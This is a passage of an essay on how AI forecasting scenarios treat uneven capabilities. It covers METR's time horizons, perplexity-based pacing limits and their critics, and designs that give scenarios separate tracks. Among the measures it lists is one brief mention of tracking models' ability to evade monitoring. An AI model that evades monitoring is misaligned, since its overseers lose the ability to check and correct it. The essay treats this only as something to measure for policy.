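A story with separate capability tracks can be just as dramatic. If AI learned to attack software three years before it learned to secure it, readers would want to know whether hospitals could hold out until the defences arrived. That story is harder to tell because readers have to keep two levels in mind. The need for a plot therefore favours a single level only because it is more convenient, and that convenience matters less for a government planning document than for a story meant to reach the public.

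Readers may also infer an AI's unstated abilities from their experience of people. Someone who can do a day-long physics calculation can almost certainly make a cup of coffee, but an AI's abilities need to be checked separately. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Claude Opus 4.5, a related model, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on software tasks.

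Institutions rely on the same assumption. A medical exam can focus on medicine because examiners assume that a candidate who passes will also recognize a joke or notice that a patient has left the room. This is why AI's unevenness worries Coey. People differ from one another too, but AI may be uneven in ways that existing institutions can't handle. For example, an AI would be dangerous if it were good at explaining bioweapons but bad at judging whether the person asking meant harm.

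Comparing AI with people would explain why Bostrom and Aschenbrenner labelled their scales with a village idiot and a high schooler, but these two examples don't prove that other writers use one level for the same reason. Still, a writer who infers an AI's untested ability from what a person could do is making a mistake.

### One well-measured series

Few domains have a measure like METR's time horizon for software, which covers models from 2019 onwards in a unit that outsiders understand. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026 to show how much AI has improved. It then warns that these results are for particular tasks and don't imply equal independence in other domains. The warning is correct, but readers will remember the 180-fold increase much more easily.

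Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart has more influence than its evidence can support. It objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. It also suggests that experts accepted the result easily because it gave rigour to a story they already believed. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

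These criticisms mainly affect comparisons between similar models, because fourteen tasks are too few to show which is better. METR's researcher makes much the same point about Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The long-run trend is more reliable, partly because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

Even a well-established trend in software doesn't establish a trend in other kinds of work. Epoch AI asks why, if AI can do most tasks that take an hour, people still write so many emails, most of which take far less. Part of the answer, according to METR's researcher, is that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The series also has no tasks that involve working with a person over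 many exchanges. If an AI reached a horizon of three years, that wouldn't show whether it could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

Using one series for everything also makes a forecast depend heavily on assumptions about the shape of that series. In the version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that METR's researcher discusses, a single parameter controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. If a scenario ties robots and medicine to the same curve, their dates also move by decades, without any new evidence about either.

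The shortage of other data constrains writers, but the software series is a sound basis for a software track. For the other tracks, a writer can use a wide range, or try one fast and one slow version. Copying the software curve onto them makes the scenario look better supported than it is.

### Rules that need a trigger

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that this left open how to measure the pace. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, offered an answer on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

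Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probability p that it gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as for someone guessing among four equally likely options. A probability of one half gives a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI measures loss on part of its own source code that it keeps out of training, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99.

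Perplexity appeals to people who believe in a single capability level because all of a language model's abilities start from pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict a vast amount of text. Pachocki argues that the many later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from this stage. If so, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would come close to directly measuring the single capability level that Moravec pictured as rising water.

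*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The OpenAI essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

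Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index called AECI:

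| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. These comparisons are strong evidence that loss is a poor measure of overall capability, but they aren't evidence against a single level of some other kind, since the capability index is also one number.

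A scenario that used loss as its single capability level would have shown AI nearly stalling until early 2026 and then taking off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet METR's time horizon had already grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss has since fallen about seven times faster, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this acceleration may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited.

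Which abilities a model will have also can't be predicted from loss alone. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. If there were a limit at a particular loss, we therefore wouldn't know which capabilities a model at that limit would have.

Companies could also manipulate the score by making their models look worse, since the limit would bar models with very low perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about less obvious ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens. Kaplan likewise warns that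 changes to the training data or the test format can change the score.

How much a cap would slow AI depends on how much progress comes from sources it doesn't restrict. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved on Epoch's index about half as fast as the best open-weight models did. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Kaplan expects a cap to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, so a cap could make AI even more uneven, with coding and mathematics moving further ahead of everything else.

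Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think companies could improve a basic standard over time, and that a standard that leaves out some kinds of progress is incomplete but not harmful. This is a reasonable defence of perplexity as a trigger, which only needs to go off early enough. But a scenario has to describe what AI can do, so a number that works well in a rule may be useless as a scenario's capability level.

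Rules can also use several triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already has thresholds in three separate categories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In December, as oaoage reports, Kaplan favoured several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring. But several triggers take longer to negotiate than one, so companies in a hurry have a practical reason to start with one number. Pachocki's wording leaves room to add others.

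### The best result and the worst result

A developer selling a general-purpose model gains if customers treat the model's mathematical proof as a sign of what it will do for their business, while a critic gains if readers treat a foolish mistake as a sign that the proof means little. Both generalize from one ability to the rest, which is justified only if abilities move together.

Neither side has to be dishonest. Coey treats the choice between AI's best and worst results as a difference in outlook, and notes that it doesn't have to determine anyone's conclusion. A pessimist could accept the best results and argue that even those won't change much. In practice, the choice and the conclusion usually go together, and both sides keep getting new examples because the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing.

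Some developers publish results that vary by task. OpenAI, for example, has published its agents' success rates on different kinds of research task. A critic could quote only the lowest rate and an investor only the highest, but a scenario writer can use both.

The argument between optimists and pessimists may nevertheless shape scenario sets. A set with one fast future and one slow future gives each side a scenario it recognizes. A future in which AI is superb at mathematics but robots are still clumsy supports neither side, even though it looks more like 2026 than the other two do. A team that chooses scenarios to represent opinions about AI can easily leave out the mixed ones.

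### Designs between one level and many

One compromise, which the OECD uses, is to keep main scenarios that differ only in the speed of progress and add variants in which memory or robotics falls behind. The main scenarios remain easy to compare, but busy readers may stop there and miss the variants. The variants also increase the OECD's set from four scenarios to twelve.

Another is to sort abilities into two or three groups and assume that the abilities in each group move together. For example, a writer could put coding, mathematics and written analysis in a group called "desk work", and robotics, driving and laboratory work in one called "physical work". With a slow and a fast path for each, there are four scenarios. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10:

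| Scenario | Desk work | Physical work | A hospital in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lull | 6 | 3 | Doctors check AI's diagnoses, and staff lift patients |
| Paper | 9 | 3 | AI diagnoses better than specialists, and staff lift patients |
| Muscle | 6 | 7 | Doctors check AI's diagnoses, and robots lift patients |
| Surge | 9 | 7 | AI diagnoses better than specialists, and robots lift patients |

A set with one slow and one fast scenario would contain only Lull and Surge. It would leave out Paper and Muscle, in which progress is fast in one domain and slow in the other. These two call for different plans, since the hospital may need fewer specialists but as many porters as before in Paper, and fewer porters but as many specialists in Muscle. Including them makes four scenarios, one fewer than the British government used, so the number of combinations doesn't justify leaving them out.

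This design leaves out differences within a group. Attacking software and securing it are both desk work, so none of the four scenarios can show attackers getting ahead of defenders. Driving and folding clothes are both physical work, though they may improve at very different speeds. The writer therefore has to draw the boundary where it matters for the decision at hand. A health department might separate diagnosis from lifting, while a security agency would separate attack from defence. Adding a third group doubles the number of scenarios to eight, and giving each of the three groups three possible speeds raises it to 27.

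Writers can also forecast separate milestones instead of using levels, as Cotra did in early 2026 for the software time horizon and for fully automated AI research. When new results arrived, Cotra raised the first forecast and left the second unchanged, which a single level would not have allowed.

Milestones are easier to check than scores from 0 to 10 if the writer defines them precisely, but a list of dates doesn't show how close AI is to the milestones it hasn't reached. If a scenario gives 2028 for automated AI research and 2033 for household robots, a planner can't tell whether the robots of 2028 are almost ready or barely work. The writer has to fill in those details for every date that matters to the plan. Someone also has to choose a few orders in which the milestones might arrive, since even five milestones have 120 possible orders.
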